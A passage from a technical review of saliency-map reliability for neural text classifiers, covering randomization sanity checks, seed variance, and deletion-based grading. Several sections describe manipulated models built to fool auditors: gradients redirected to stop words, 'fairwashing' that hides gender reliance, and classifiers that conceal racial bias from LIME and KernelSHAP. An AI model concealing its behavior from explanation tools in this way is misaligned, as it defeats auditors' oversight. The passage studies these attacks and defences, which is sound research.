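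The label randomization test shuffles the labels of the training images and trains a second network until it has memorized more than 95 percent of them. This network can only guess the labels of new images. If its maps still match those of a properly trained network, the method can't be explaining how images relate to labels. For example, if the diagnoses for a set of CT scans are randomly reassigned and the explanation stays the same, it wasn't explaining anything about the diagnoses.

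Plain gradient maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, did much worse because its maps barely changed no matter how many layers of an ImageNet photo classifier had random weights. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model.

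Integrated gradients and gradient × input gave mixed results. In their maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost immediately when they kept the signs.

A made-up image of four pixels, with brightness values 0, 0, 1 and 1, shows how both can happen. Suppose the gradients are 0.3, −0.5, 0.4 and −0.2 in the trained network, and −0.1, 0.6, −0.3 and 0.5 in the random one. Gradient × input then gives 0, 0, 0.4 and −0.2 for the first network and 0, 0, −0.3 and 0.5 for the second. Both maps highlight the bright pixels, because a dark pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, but the signs of the bright pixels' scores are reversed.

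### Randomizing BERT from the top down

Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues repeated the cascade on a BERT classifier trained on SST-2 in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (2021). They used integrated gradients and drew new random weights ten times for each layer. They compared maps by cosine similarity, which is 0 for unrelated maps and −1 if every score flips sign. The median similarity to the original maps fell to about zero. The maps they show from a BERT trained on shuffled labels also look quite different from the originals.

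They attribute the contrast with images to the input being less visible in a text map. In an image, each score is a pixel value multiplied by a gradient, so the map keeps the outline of the picture. A word's score is the sum of such products over hundreds of embedding dimensions. Positive and negative products cancel, so the total shows little of the embedding.

That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the researchers compared the maps for images mainly by visual similarity and those for text by cosine similarity. When they applied signed rank correlation to both, the median was close to zero for images as well. The choice of measure could therefore account for much of the difference between images and text. The text results also cover at most ten sentences, and only integrated gradients, with and without the final multiplication by the input.

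As a side result, they measured how much a map changes when the input changes very slightly, with lower values for more stable maps. For integrated gradients, the average over ten sentences was 0.330 for the trained BERT and 0.281 after they replaced everything above the lowest encoder layer with random weights. The maps were thus slightly more stable after the model had lost nearly all its learning, so stability alone is not evidence that a map reflects what the model learned.

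### The same top words with and without training

A headline about Nokia shares, which had fallen by half since the start of the year, produced the opposite result. A trained and an untrained classifier both labeled it negative, and the same eight tokens scored highest in both plain gradient maps: "nokia", "shares", "hit", "euros", "friday", "down", a comma and a period. A developer who saw only the trained model's map might have taken the highlighted "down" as proof that the model had learned to recognize bad financial news.

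The example comes from Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021), in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, who ran a much larger comparison than Kokhlikyan and colleagues. They used four datasets: financial headlines, SST-2, IMDB and short biographies that a model sorts into 28 professions. They combined each dataset with four pretrained encoders, which turn a text into vectors. These were BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each. A head on top of the encoder averages the token vectors and passes the result through two newly added layers to produce the logits.

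For each of the 16 combinations, the researchers compared three classifiers. They trained the first normally. They trained the second on the same data with the same settings, but started its head from different random weights. The third, which they call untrained, was the first classifier with new random weights in its head. They then compared the highest-scoring quarter of tokens in each map. Overlap is again the number of shared tokens divided by the number of distinct tokens in the two sets. They counted only texts that both models labeled the same way.

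Besides three gradient methods, they tested KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by running the model on copies of the text with various sets of tokens blanked out. The table gives the average overlaps.

| Method | Two trained models (%) | Trained and untrained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated gradients | 56 | 50 |
| KernelSHAP | 65 | 29 |

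If two maps each marked a random quarter of a text's L tokens, they would share L/16 tokens on average and together cover L/4 + L/4 − L/16 = 7L/16. The overlap expected by chance is therefore about one seventh, or 14 percent. An overlap of 68 percent is far higher and means that the two quarters share about four in five of their tokens.

The problem with the gradient methods is that a trained model's map overlaps about as much with the map from a model with a random head as with the map from another trained model. For the plain gradient, the two overlaps differed by 10 points or less in 14 of the 16 combinations. For KernelSHAP, they always differed by more than 10 points.

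The KernelSHAP average of 29 percent also includes an outlier, without which it would be 25 percent. With RoBERTa on IMDB, the overlap between the trained and untrained models was 85 percent, while no other combination exceeded 45 percent. Deleting nearly all the tokens didn't change the untrained model's prediction in that case, so it apparently gave every review the same label.

### Why the two studies disagree

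The conflict comes partly from the word "untrained". Zafar and colleagues randomized only the head, so their untrained model kept the trained model's entire encoder, including any layers that training had adjusted. The second trained model had less in common with the first, because training may have changed the last two layers of its encoder differently.

The accuracy figures show that the untrained models still carried information about sentiment. SST-2 has two labels in nearly equal numbers, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50 percent. The four untrained models scored 21, 22, 30 and 80 percent. A model can't be wrong 79 percent of the time by luck on a test set of that size. The encoder must still have separated positive sentences from negative ones, and the random head attached the labels the wrong way round. Swapping the two labels would raise the BERT version's accuracy from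 21 to 79 percent.

This also limits which texts were compared. The trained BERT was right on 87 percent of the SST-2 sentences and the untrained one on 21 percent, so both could be right on at most 21 percent and both wrong on at most 13 percent. The overlap for this pair is therefore based on at most about a third of the sentences.

The treatment of signs also matters, as a little algebra shows. Write h for the averaged vector that the encoder passes to the head, Jᵢ for the matrix of derivatives of h with respect to the embedding xᵢ, and v for the gradient of one label's logit with respect to h. By the chain rule,

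∇ᵢf = Jᵢᵀ v

Zafar and colleagues scored each token by the L2 norm ‖Jᵢᵀ v‖. A new head changes v but not the Jᵢ. A word that moves h strongly in many directions has a large Jᵢ, so it will score high for almost any v. The encoder alone can then determine much of the ranking, which would explain why a random head made so little difference.

Multiplying all the weights in the last layer by −1 turns v into −v, which changes the sign of every signed score, such as xᵢ · (Jᵢᵀ v), but leaves every L2 score the same. The usual methods of drawing random weights are as likely to produce a set of weights as its negative. So for every random head whose signed map correlates with the original at 0.8, there is an equally likely one whose map correlates at −0.8. The median correlation over many heads therefore has to be about zero, even if the encoder largely determines the sizes of the scores. The same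 is true of integrated gradients when it uses signed scores.

That makes the result of Kokhlikyan and colleagues weaker than it looks. When layers are randomized from the top down, the last layer is random at every stage, so a median near zero could mean either that the new maps were unrelated to the original or that they were a mix of near copies and mirror images of it. They report that the rank correlations varied more for text than for images, so a mix remains possible. The average absolute correlation, along with the overlap between the top words, would be a better summary.

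KernelSHAP fits this account. It was the only method in the table with signed scores, and its maps changed most when the head was randomized. The two studies are therefore compatible. Randomizing the head changes which words count for a label and which count against it, but has much less effect on which words get a large gradient.

This doesn't mean developers should switch to signed scores. Zafar and colleagues dropped gradient × input because it did poorly in a deletion test, in which they blanked out tokens from the highest score down until the label changed. For the trained BERT on SST-2, they had to blank out an average of 50 percent of the tokens when ranking by the L2 norm of the gradient, 62 percent with gradient × input, and 61 percent in random order. A method can respond to the learned weights and still be no better than chance at finding the words that keep a prediction in place.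 Random scores would pass any test that only requires the map to change.

### When two maps should look alike

Failing the test may not prove much either. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the image experiments used pictures with one centered object. Pictures in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contain only a digit. A trained network has to rely on the digit, and a random network may also respond mostly to it. An accurate method could therefore produce nearly identical maps for the two networks and fail the test.

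They argue, in terms of causal inference, that the task confounds the model's effect on the map because it affects both what the trained model learns and which images the researchers use to compare maps. They address this by using tasks for which a trained network should rely on parts of the image that an untrained network wouldn't be expected to favor.

In one such task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each MNIST image. They trained one network to name the digit and another to name the added shape, each with 99 percent accuracy. In another task, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to give the pair the espresso's label. In both tasks, the maps for the trained network highlighted the relevant object and differed from those for a random network. This was true even of guided backpropagation, the method that had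 failed the original test.

Their own evidence has a weakness, since it consists largely of example maps that the reader compares by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned is a poor way to judge maps. The new tasks also don't show that guided backpropagation is reliable on ordinary photographs, where its maps still stayed the same as the network lost what it had learned. But the argument does change how to interpret a failed test, because similar maps are suspicious only if the two models should be using different parts of the input.

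The same doubt applies to the Nokia headline. Perhaps the pretrained encoder already responds strongly to "down" and "shares", so nearly any head placed on it would too. Both maps would then be right, but a developer couldn't use the words that appear in both to find out what the model had learned from labeled headlines. Researchers could settle this with a text version of the espresso task, by joining a film review to an unrelated news item, training the model to judge only the review, and checking whether the map still highlights the news.

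Zafar and colleagues draw a second conclusion from their untrained models that has a similar problem. On the deletion test, the maps for these models usually beat a random order. For the untrained BERT on SST-2, changing the label took blanking out 26 percent of the tokens in KernelSHAP's order, compared with 49 percent in a random order. They count this as a failure because an untrained model has nothing to explain. But a model with a random head still computes a label from the words, and an accurate map of that computation should find the words that matter to it. The finding is better read as a warning about the deletion test. Good results show that a map fits the model being tested, whether or not that model is trained, and Zafar and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting scores for both an untrained model and the trained one.

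### Retraining with a new seed

The comparison between two trained models addresses the separate question of whether the map depends on random choices in training, such as the starting weights of the head. A number called the seed controls these choices. Two runs with different seeds usually reach similar accuracy, and a developer may keep either model. If their maps differ, the explanation can seem to depend on luck.

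Zafar and colleagues present their comparison as a test of implementation invariance, a principle from the 2017 paper that introduced integrated gradients. Under this principle, two models that give the same output for every possible input should receive the same attributions, however differently they are built. The principle doesn't apply to the two trained models, because they chose the same label for only 88 to 98 percent of the test texts, depending on the dataset and encoder.

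The principle always holds for several methods. Leave-one-out, gradient × input and integrated gradients depend only on the function f, its gradients and the chosen baseline. Two models with the same f everywhere have the same gradients and the same response to every deletion, so their maps must match. If one of these methods gives two models different maps, the models must compute different functions.

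Two models can agree on every example in a test set and still rely on different words. For example, one sentiment model might add 2 to the logit when a review contains "great" and ignore "superb", while another does the reverse. If every test review contains both words or neither, the models agree on all of them. On a review with both words, leave-one-out gives "great" and "superb" scores of 2 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 2 for the second. Both maps are correct, and the models' outputs would differ on a review with only one of the words.

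The two BERT models' saliency maps agreed much more on some real sentences than on others. Both models labeled as positive an SST-2 review that praises "a deftly wrought suspense yarn". Under the plain gradient, the first model's six top tokens included "substance", "rather" and "coloring", while the second's included "heart", "suspense" and two pieces of "deftly". Only "at" and "yarn" were in both sets. For another review, which describes "an infectious cultural fable", the two models had the same five top tokens.

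How much this matters depends on what the map is for. Someone debugging one classifier needs a map of that classifier, so a model trained with another seed is irrelevant. But a researcher who wants to learn how texts express sentiment, or what training on IMDB generally produces, can't rely on a map from a single training run.

All the models in this comparison shared their pretrained encoders. In *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022) also varied the pretraining. They used ten MultiBERTs, versions of BERT that differ only in the random weights they had at the start of pretraining, trained each on SST-2, and compared the maps of every pair of models. Their own method, ALTI, estimates how much each token contributes to the vectors in every layer of the encoder and combines these estimates from the bottom layer to the top.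 ALTI's maps were more consistent across the ten models than those of the gradient methods, both in the top quarter of the tokens and in the whole ranking.

Ferrando and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, but they acknowledge that ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the encoder and can't give separate maps for separate labels. Its maps may be more consistent across models because it leaves out a part in which the models differ. If someone replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, ALTI would return exactly the same map, so it would fail the untrained-model test completely.

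Yet ALTI did well in deletion tests. For BERT on SST-2, removing the words ALTI ranked highest lowered confidence by an average of 0.317, compared with 0.223 for the best gradient method. ALTI doesn't use the head, so its success again suggests that relevant words are identified mostly in the encoder.

The disagreement can look much worse with many seeds instead of two. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, used CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT with 110 million parameters. They trained it 200 times to tell opinion pieces from news reports in the Belgian French-language press. The seed determined the starting weights of the head, the order of the training texts and which units the network temporarily switched off during training. Accuracy ranged from 93.1 to 96.6 percent. The 100 most accurate models all scored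 at least 95.4 percent, and the differences among them were not statistically significant.

Bogaert and colleagues then computed maps for two short news texts. The correlation between different models' maps was 0.15 for one text and 0.39 for the other. Choosing only the 50 most accurate models raised these figures slightly, to 0.18 and 0.47. Three models trained with different seeds all correctly classified a third text as news, but two of their maps emphasized punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the other emphasized the words for "parties", "government" and "European Union".

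Two texts are too few for a general estimate, and the gap between 0.15 and 0.39 shows how much the choice of text matters. The method may also have caused some of the differences between maps. Bogaert and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the model's output and divides it among the units of each layer, down to the words. Because it works layer by layer, it may give different maps for two networks that compute the same function, which integrated gradients can't do. Their results therefore don't show how much of the difference between maps comes from the models and how much from the method.

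Their recommendation holds in either case. They argue that a map from one run is partly arbitrary when many equally good models would have produced different maps, and that researchers should report how each word's score varies across runs. This takes considerable computation, because each additional map requires training another model. For comparison, they also built a logistic regression on 19 features of the text, such as the proportion of adjectives. Training it always gives the same solution, so its maps never vary, but its accuracy was only 88.9 percent.

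### Scoring whole sentences

Similar models that often disagree about single words might agree more about larger units. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) repeated both comparisons with scores for whole sentences. They used the same four encoders with film reviews, medical abstracts and Wikipedia articles, which made 12 combinations. To score a sentence with KernelSHAP, they blanked out the whole sentence instead of single tokens.

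The overlap between two trained models was higher with sentences than with words in 8 of the 12 combinations. The median overlap was 5 to 22 points higher for the film reviews and medical abstracts, but 4 to 25 points lower for the Wikipedia articles. Overlap between trained and untrained models should be low, and it was lower with sentences in 10 of the 12 combinations. With integrated gradients, sentences increased the overlap between trained models in most cases, but also increased it between trained and untrained models.

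Part of the KernelSHAP result may arise because a text has fewer sentences than words. In a text of four sentences, the top quarter is a single sentence. Two random choices would match only a quarter of the time, so the median overlap would be zero, compared with about 14 percent for words. In the comparison with untrained models, sentences would therefore appear to have a 14-point advantage even if the two maps were unrelated. The reported advantages were mostly between 5 and 23 points.

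Zafar and colleagues also found a source of disagreement that has nothing to do with the model. KernelSHAP tries only a sample of the possible deletions, so two runs can give different maps for the same model and text. They ran it ten times on each text and compared the top quarters. On film reviews, the overlap between runs was 62 to 67 points higher for sentences than for words, depending on the encoder. Since no overlap can exceed 100 percent, the word-level maps of at least half the reviews must have overlapped by 38 percent or less.

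Oddly, that is less agreement than the 68 percent overlap the earlier study found between the KernelSHAP maps of two separately trained BERT models on IMDB. This could happen if the earlier study used the same sample of deletions for both models, because the two maps would then share sampling errors. A developer who gets different KernelSHAP maps from two models should therefore run the method several times on one of them before attributing the difference to the seed.

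## Can a model's gradients be made to point at irrelevant words?

Two classifiers trained with different seeds can have different saliency maps because they rely on different words, but a gradient map can also change completely when the model's predictions hardly change. In 2020, Wang and colleagues built a sentiment classifier whose predictions matched those of an ordinary BERT classifier 99 percent of the time. The highest score in the new classifier's gradient map nearly always went to a stop word, a very common word such as "of" or "the".

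### A tiny wave with a steep slope

This is possible because a prediction is the height of a function at one point and a gradient is its slope there. Consider a model with two inputs:

f = x₁ + 0.001·sin(10000·x₂)

A sine stays between −1 and 1, so the second term never moves the output by more than 0.001 from x₁. For practical purposes the model ignores x₂. The gradients are

∂f/∂x₁ = 1 and ∂f/∂x₂ = 10·cos(10000·x₂)

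The second gradient can reach 10, because the sine rises and falls so quickly that each tiny rise is steep. At x₁ = x₂ = 1, the scores are:

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 1 | −9.52 |
| Leave-one-out (input set to zero) | 1 | −0.0003 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 1 | −0.0003 |

Gradient × input gives by far the larger score to the input that has almost no effect. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) generalize this example in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Adding ε·sin(m·x) to a model's loss changes the loss by at most ε, but it can change the gradient for each input by as much as m·ε, and m can be arbitrarily large.

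Gradients are even less constrained for text classifiers. A text classifier only receives the isolated points in embedding space that correspond to words, whereas a gradient describes how the output changes with small movements to points that correspond to no word. Two classifiers could therefore return identical outputs for every possible text and still have entirely different gradients. If they also had the same outputs at all the points between words, their gradients would be the same.

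### Why integrated gradients resists

In the example, integrated gradients averages the slope along its path, so the sine's steep rises and falls cancel. This leaves only the change in the second term between x₂ = 0 and x₂ = 1, which can't exceed 0.001 in size.

The cancellation requires enough points on the path. With only ten, at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, x₂ gets a score of −1.26, larger in size than the score of x₁. Comparing the sum of the scores, −0.26, with the rise in the output, almost 1, would expose the mistake.

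Even an exact calculation can go wrong when two inputs interact. Suppose the model is

f = x₁ + 0.001·sin(10000·(x₂ − x₃))

and all three inputs equal 1. Along the path from zero, x₂ and x₃ are always equal, so the sine stays at zero, where it is steepest. Integrated gradients gives x₂ a score of 10 and x₃ a score of −10. These cancel, so the total is correct and the usual check finds nothing wrong, although neither input can move the output by more than about 0.001. Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not the individual scores, so integrated gradients is harder to mislead than the plain gradient without being immune.

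### What happened to BERT's maps

Wang and colleagues tested BERT models on SST-2, SNLI, SQuAD and a set of short biographies, which the model had to classify as describing surgeons or physicians. They compared each model with a manipulated counterpart that had large gradients on stop words. The table gives the percentage of texts in which a stop word had the highest score, first for the original model and then for the manipulated one. Gradient × input here means the absolute value of the dot product.

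| Task | Gradient × input | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 13.9 → 97.2 | 12.5 → 95.5 | 10.0 → 10.0 |
| Entailment | 5.1 → 79.2 | 4.9 → 72.1 | 4.0 → 3.9 |
| Question answering | 12.1 → 40.8 | 12.8 → 40.3 | 7.9 → 13.6 |
| Biographies | 2.9 → 87.9 | 1.9 → 78.9 | 2.9 → 6.7 |

The manipulated entailment model's predictions matched the original model's 98 percent of the time. Accuracy on sentiment fell only from 92.7 to 92.2 percent, so a user who looked only at the predicted labels would not have noticed the manipulation.

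Question answering was harder to manipulate. Stop words' share of the total score rose from 22.5 to 29.6 percent, compared with a rise from 24.2 to 78.1 percent for sentiment. The question-answering model's F1 score also fell slightly, from 85.2 to 83.3.

SmoothGrad gave little protection, although it also averages gradients. In the sine example, averaging over enough random noise samples would bring the slope for x₂ close to zero, but with 50 samples the error would typically still be about 1, as large as the slope for x₁. BERT's false gradients may also have extended over wider regions than the noise covered.

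In the table, the manipulation appears to have almost no effect on integrated gradients, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the close match between the two models' outputs. But with a second version of the manipulated sentiment model, a stop word came first in 46.7 percent of the integrated-gradients maps, and accuracy was 92.7 percent, the same as the original model's. The corresponding version for entailment raised the share of maps with a stop word first to only 6.2 percent.

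The manipulation also misled input reduction. The proportion of reduced inputs containing only stop words rose from 4.8 to 28.3 percent for sentiment and from 2.7 to 33.9 percent for entailment, where only words in the premise could be deleted. A wider search raised the sentiment figure to 49.5 percent. The proportion for question answering practically did not change.

The false gradients pushed the search toward stop words, but the model did give those stop words the same label as the full text. The original model might well have done the same, although the 99 percent agreement was measured on complete sentences and may not hold for fragments.

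Wang and colleagues had removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the biographies data to encourage the model to rely on gender. In the original model, gradient × input scored gender pronouns 15.2 percent above the average token. In the manipulated model, it scored them 55.9 percent below average, so an auditor using this map could have missed the bias. Integrated gradients still scored the pronouns well above average, by 53.9 percent compared with 42.7 percent in the original model.

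The effect occurs in an LSTM sentiment model as well as in BERT. The proportion of the LSTM's saliency maps in which a stop word ranked highest rose from 0.9 to 71.2 percent under gradient × input, and from 4.8 to 5.9 percent under integrated gradients.

### Logits have a freedom of their own

A gradient map can also explain a logit instead of a probability, and manipulating this kind of map doesn't require steep waves. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that this amount can be any function of the input.

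Suppose a sentiment model has a logit of 2·great for "positive" and 0 for "negative", where each word counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it isn't. If we add 5·the to both logits, a review with both words gets logits of 7 and 5 instead of 2 and 0, and the confidence in "positive" stays at 0.88. But the gradient of the positive logit is now 5 for "the" and 2 for "great". Integrated gradients and leave-one-out also give "the" a score of 5, because the word raises that logit by 5. These scores are accurate for the positive logit, but they don't explain why the model chose "positive" over "negative", since "the" raises both logits equally.

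The choice between logits and probabilities matters in practice because software usually computes maps before the softmax, according to Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020) in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023), maps based on an altered image classifier's logits kept highlighting the upper left corner of a picture, while maps based on its probabilities were the same as before the alteration.

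Explaining the probability avoids this fault but can introduce another. Srinivas and Fleuret observe that the gradient of the loss is close to zero when a model is very confident, so small accidents of training can dominate it. With two labels, the gradient of the log of the confidence equals the gradient of the gap between the two logits multiplied by one minus the confidence, so a confidence of 0.99 shrinks it to a hundredth of the gap's gradient. The gap is a better quantity to explain, because an amount added to both logits cancels and high confidence doesn't shrink the gradient. None of these choices would have prevented the result of Wang and colleagues, who already used the gradient of the loss on the predicted label, which depends only on the probabilities.

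Although logit gradients can be arbitrary, those of ordinary image classifiers often highlight sensible parts of a picture. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier's logits also contain a rough model of what the images in each class look like, which the gradients reflect. To test this, they used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, to train one network to improve this hidden model and another to make it worse. The first network had clearer gradient maps, which were better at finding pixels that could be removed without harm. The second had the noisiest maps but was the more accurate of the two, at 74.87 percent compared with 72.20 (an ordinary network reached 78.01), so good accuracy doesn't guarantee good gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret advise practitioners to avoid logit gradients where they can, though they did not test text classifiers.

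### A worst case

The manipulated BERT models prove that a model can predict well and still have misleading gradients. They don't show that this happens by accident, since someone has to build such a model on purpose. Wang and colleagues describe their work as a worst-case stress test, in which the adversary is a developer whose model outsiders inspect. Synonym swaps can also disturb saliency maps, but they are a different threat because they change the input rather than the model.

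Evidence about ordinary classifiers has to come from tests like the earlier deletion experiments. In those experiments, gradient × input matched an exhaustive search in one case and did no better than chance in another. A developer who trained a model in good faith has more reason to worry about that chance-level result than about deliberate manipulation.

### Methods that don't use gradients

LIME and KernelSHAP use only the model's outputs, so false gradients can't affect them. But both can fail in a different way, because they rely on altered inputs that are often unlike real data.

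Anders and colleagues give a simple example of how much a model's gradients can change while its decisions stay the same. A bank scores loan applicants by 0.9·gender + 0.1·income, with gender equal to 1 for men and −1 for women. If tax is always 0.4 of income, the bank can add taxes as a third feature through the term 1000·(0.4·income − taxes), which is zero for every real applicant. All its decisions stay the same, but the gradients become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1000 for taxes, so gender looks unimportant. Leave-one-out also fails here. Setting income to zero while keeping taxes changes the score enormously, because the added term is not zero for someone who pays income tax on no income.

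They argue that, in general, training determines a model's behavior only in the directions in which real data vary. They altered image networks so that the saliency maps showed the number 42, while accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. The same altered network produced misleading maps with the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, which is another reason not to treat integrated gradients as a safeguard.

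In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) exploited the difference between real and altered inputs. They started with classifiers that decided only by race or gender, using data on criminal defendants, crime in US communities and credit applicants. They then modified the classifiers to give unbiased answers on the artificial inputs that LIME and KernelSHAP create, while still making biased decisions about real cases. LIME ranked an innocuous feature first for every held-out defendant and community, and for 91 percent of the credit applicants. KernelSHAP did so for 84 percent of defendants, every community and 85 percent of applicants.

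The results for KernelSHAP are less alarming than they look, because the classifiers designed to mislead it also changed some of the original decisions. They agreed with the original classifiers in only 91 percent of cases for defendants, 80 percent for applicants and 75 percent for communities, while those designed to mislead LIME always agreed. All three datasets were tables of numbers and categories, so these experiments don't measure whether the same weakness exists for text. It could, because deleting or masking words produces unusual texts.

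Wang and colleagues recommend using several methods that differ as much as possible. This has some support, since classifiers designed to mislead LIME failed to mislead KernelSHAP. Wang and colleagues left open whether one model could mislead every kind of method at once. Methods often disagree about ordinary models too, so disagreement does not prove manipulation.

It would help to follow a disagreement with a direct test. If gradient × input gives a stop word the highest score, an auditor can delete the word, or replace it with others that fit the sentence, and record the change in the model's confidence. In the biographies, changing "she" to "he" throughout would be a more relevant test of gender bias than any map. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove that methods such as integrated gradients and SHAP can do no better than random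 guessing at inferring a model's behavior. They conclude that for a clearly defined question, running the model repeatedly can work better.

### Detection and later models

Wang and colleagues say that false gradients are difficult to detect from the weights alone. They suggest that an auditor could train the model further to try to remove the manipulation, but note that this also changes the model. A new saliency map might then differ because the old one was false or because the model now works differently.

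Anders and colleagues propose removing the part of the gradient that points away from real data. In the loan example, this removes the false weight on income and taxes. For small photographs, estimating which directions to keep took about 48 hours on four graphics processors. They left text to future work. Word embeddings are isolated points, so it isn't obvious which directions to keep between them. The most natural choice would be the direction from one word to another, but one could then simply replace the word and run the model.

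Defenses against the attack on LIME and KernelSHAP have advanced further. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes several that either create more realistic altered inputs or discard the abnormal ones, and *SHLIME* (2025) continues this work. Most of these defenses were tested on tabular data. Baniecki and Biecek list attacks specific to language among the problems that existing defenses don't clearly address.

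Recent work on larger models addresses related problems. *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026) changes the saliency maps of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, while keeping its predictions, but does so by altering the input. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) describes the opposite fault in language models, which occurs without an adversary. Both the plain gradient and integrated gradients give a token too little credit when the model's output is nearly flat around the token and along the whole path from a baseline, even though a moderate change to the token would alter the output. Neither paper tests whether someone could redirect the gradients of a large language model while preserving its answers, and there seems to be no published repeat of the 2020 experiment at that scale. The mathematics doesn't depend on size, but the weaker result on question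 answering suggests that the difficulty may vary considerably between tasks.

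## Do the tests used to grade saliency maps share the fault?

Researchers grade saliency maps with deletion tests, which rely on the model's confidence on partly deleted text. Input reduction showed that a model can be highly confident on a meaningless fragment, so a grade could be as misleading as the map itself.

### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

The two standard grades, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, come from *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of language tasks in which human annotators marked the passages that support each label. Let r be the highlighted words of a text x, and x∖r the words that remain without them. Then

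sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r)

comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x∖r)

Sufficiency is the confidence a model loses when it sees only the highlighted words, so a lower value is better. Comprehensiveness is the confidence it loses when those words are missing, so a higher value is better. If a model has a confidence of 0.90 on a full review, 0.85 on the highlighted words alone and 0.30 on the rest, the map scores 0.05 for sufficiency and 0.60 for comprehensiveness. A map doesn't specify how many words count as highlighted. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) averages each score over the top 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of the words.

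For the question about Astor's money, a map that highlighted only "did" would have a sufficiency of 0.78 − 0.91 = −0.13, because the model was more confident on that word than on the full question. Highlighting the whole question would give 0. Lower is better, so "did" would score better than the full question, even though Feng and colleagues refused to call that fragment an explanation.

Comprehensiveness has a related problem. When the words the map ranks highest are deleted, the model's confidence may fall because those words were evidence, or because the remaining text is unlike the training data. Confidence may also stay high because the model is overconfident on fragments, in which case the map scores poorly because of a flaw in the model.

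Subtracting one score from the other makes the dependence on fragments plain:

comprehensiveness − sufficiency = f(y | r) − f(y | x∖r)

The model's behavior on the full text, which the map is supposed to explain, affects this combined score only by determining the label y.

### An answer that no training example taught

People had worried about out-of-distribution inputs for years before 2021, usually because a fall in confidence has two possible causes. Hase and colleagues think this argument is too weak. They object that, for one particular trained model, removing the words certainly caused the fall, and that a model familiar with fragments would have been a different model.

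Hase and colleagues argue that people expect a saliency map to show what the model learned to treat as evidence. But a model has learned nothing about inputs that never occurred in training, so its output on them depends heavily on the random seed and on its prior, the tendencies it had before it saw any data. A map or grade that uses these outputs therefore shows something other than what its reader expects. They call such explanations "socially misaligned", a term from Jacovi and Goldberg.

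One example is a BERT model that classifies single words from a sentiment dictionary. The test measures a word's importance by replacing it with the mask token, a special symbol that marks a gap. The test therefore compares every word with the same input, a lone mask, which never appeared as a labeled training example.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose two such models, trained with different seeds, both label "good" positive and "bad" negative with a confidence of 0.95. The first model gives a lone mask a 0.90 probability of being positive, and the second gives it 0.20. The importance scores are:

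| Word | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| good | 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05 | 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75 |
| bad | 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85 | 0.95 − 0.80 = 0.15 |

The two models can agree on every word in the dictionary, but the first seems to depend on negative words and the second on positive ones.

The importance of the objection depends on the reader's purpose. A developer who expects users to send broken or truncated text has good reason to ask how the model handles it, whatever causes that behavior. Someone who wants to know what a classifier learned from film reviews can't find out from its response to an input that contains only a mask token.

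### Five ways to remove a word

"Deleting a word" can mean several different operations, and Hase and colleagues compared five:

- cut the word out, which shortens the text
- replace it with the mask token
- replace its embedding with a vector of zeros
- stop the network's attention mechanism from reading that position
- let a language model fill the gap, and average the classifier's predictions over the likely fillings

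They trained ten BERT and ten RoBERTa classifiers on each of SNLI and SST-2, used five methods to remove a random 20, 50 or 80 percent of the words, and measured accuracy. Every method removed the same words, so they took any difference in accuracy between methods as a sign of how strange the altered text was to the model.

Using the mask token and blocking attention did best, while filling the gaps was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. With BERT on SST-2, zero vectors lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 points more than mask tokens did. This raises a concern about integrated gradients, which often uses an all-zero baseline. Hase and colleagues used mask tokens for its baseline instead.

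The last result is surprising, since a filled gap should look more like ordinary text than an empty one. But accuracy is an imperfect measure of how strange a text looks to a classifier. If a language model fills the gap in "a ___ film" with "dull" where the reviewer wrote "great", the text is still normal but has the opposite meaning, and a good classifier will change its answer. Accuracy would then be low because the filling changed the evidence, rather than because it confused the classifier.

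### Training on partly deleted text

As a remedy, Hase and colleagues propose making fragments familiar by including them in training. For every example in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps a random 5, 10, 20 or 50 percent of the words and has the same label as the original. The model learns to be less confident when a fragment carries little information about the label, even though low confidence is not explicitly rewarded. If the fragment "a man" occurs equally often with all three SNLI labels, the model minimizes its loss by giving each label a probability of one third.

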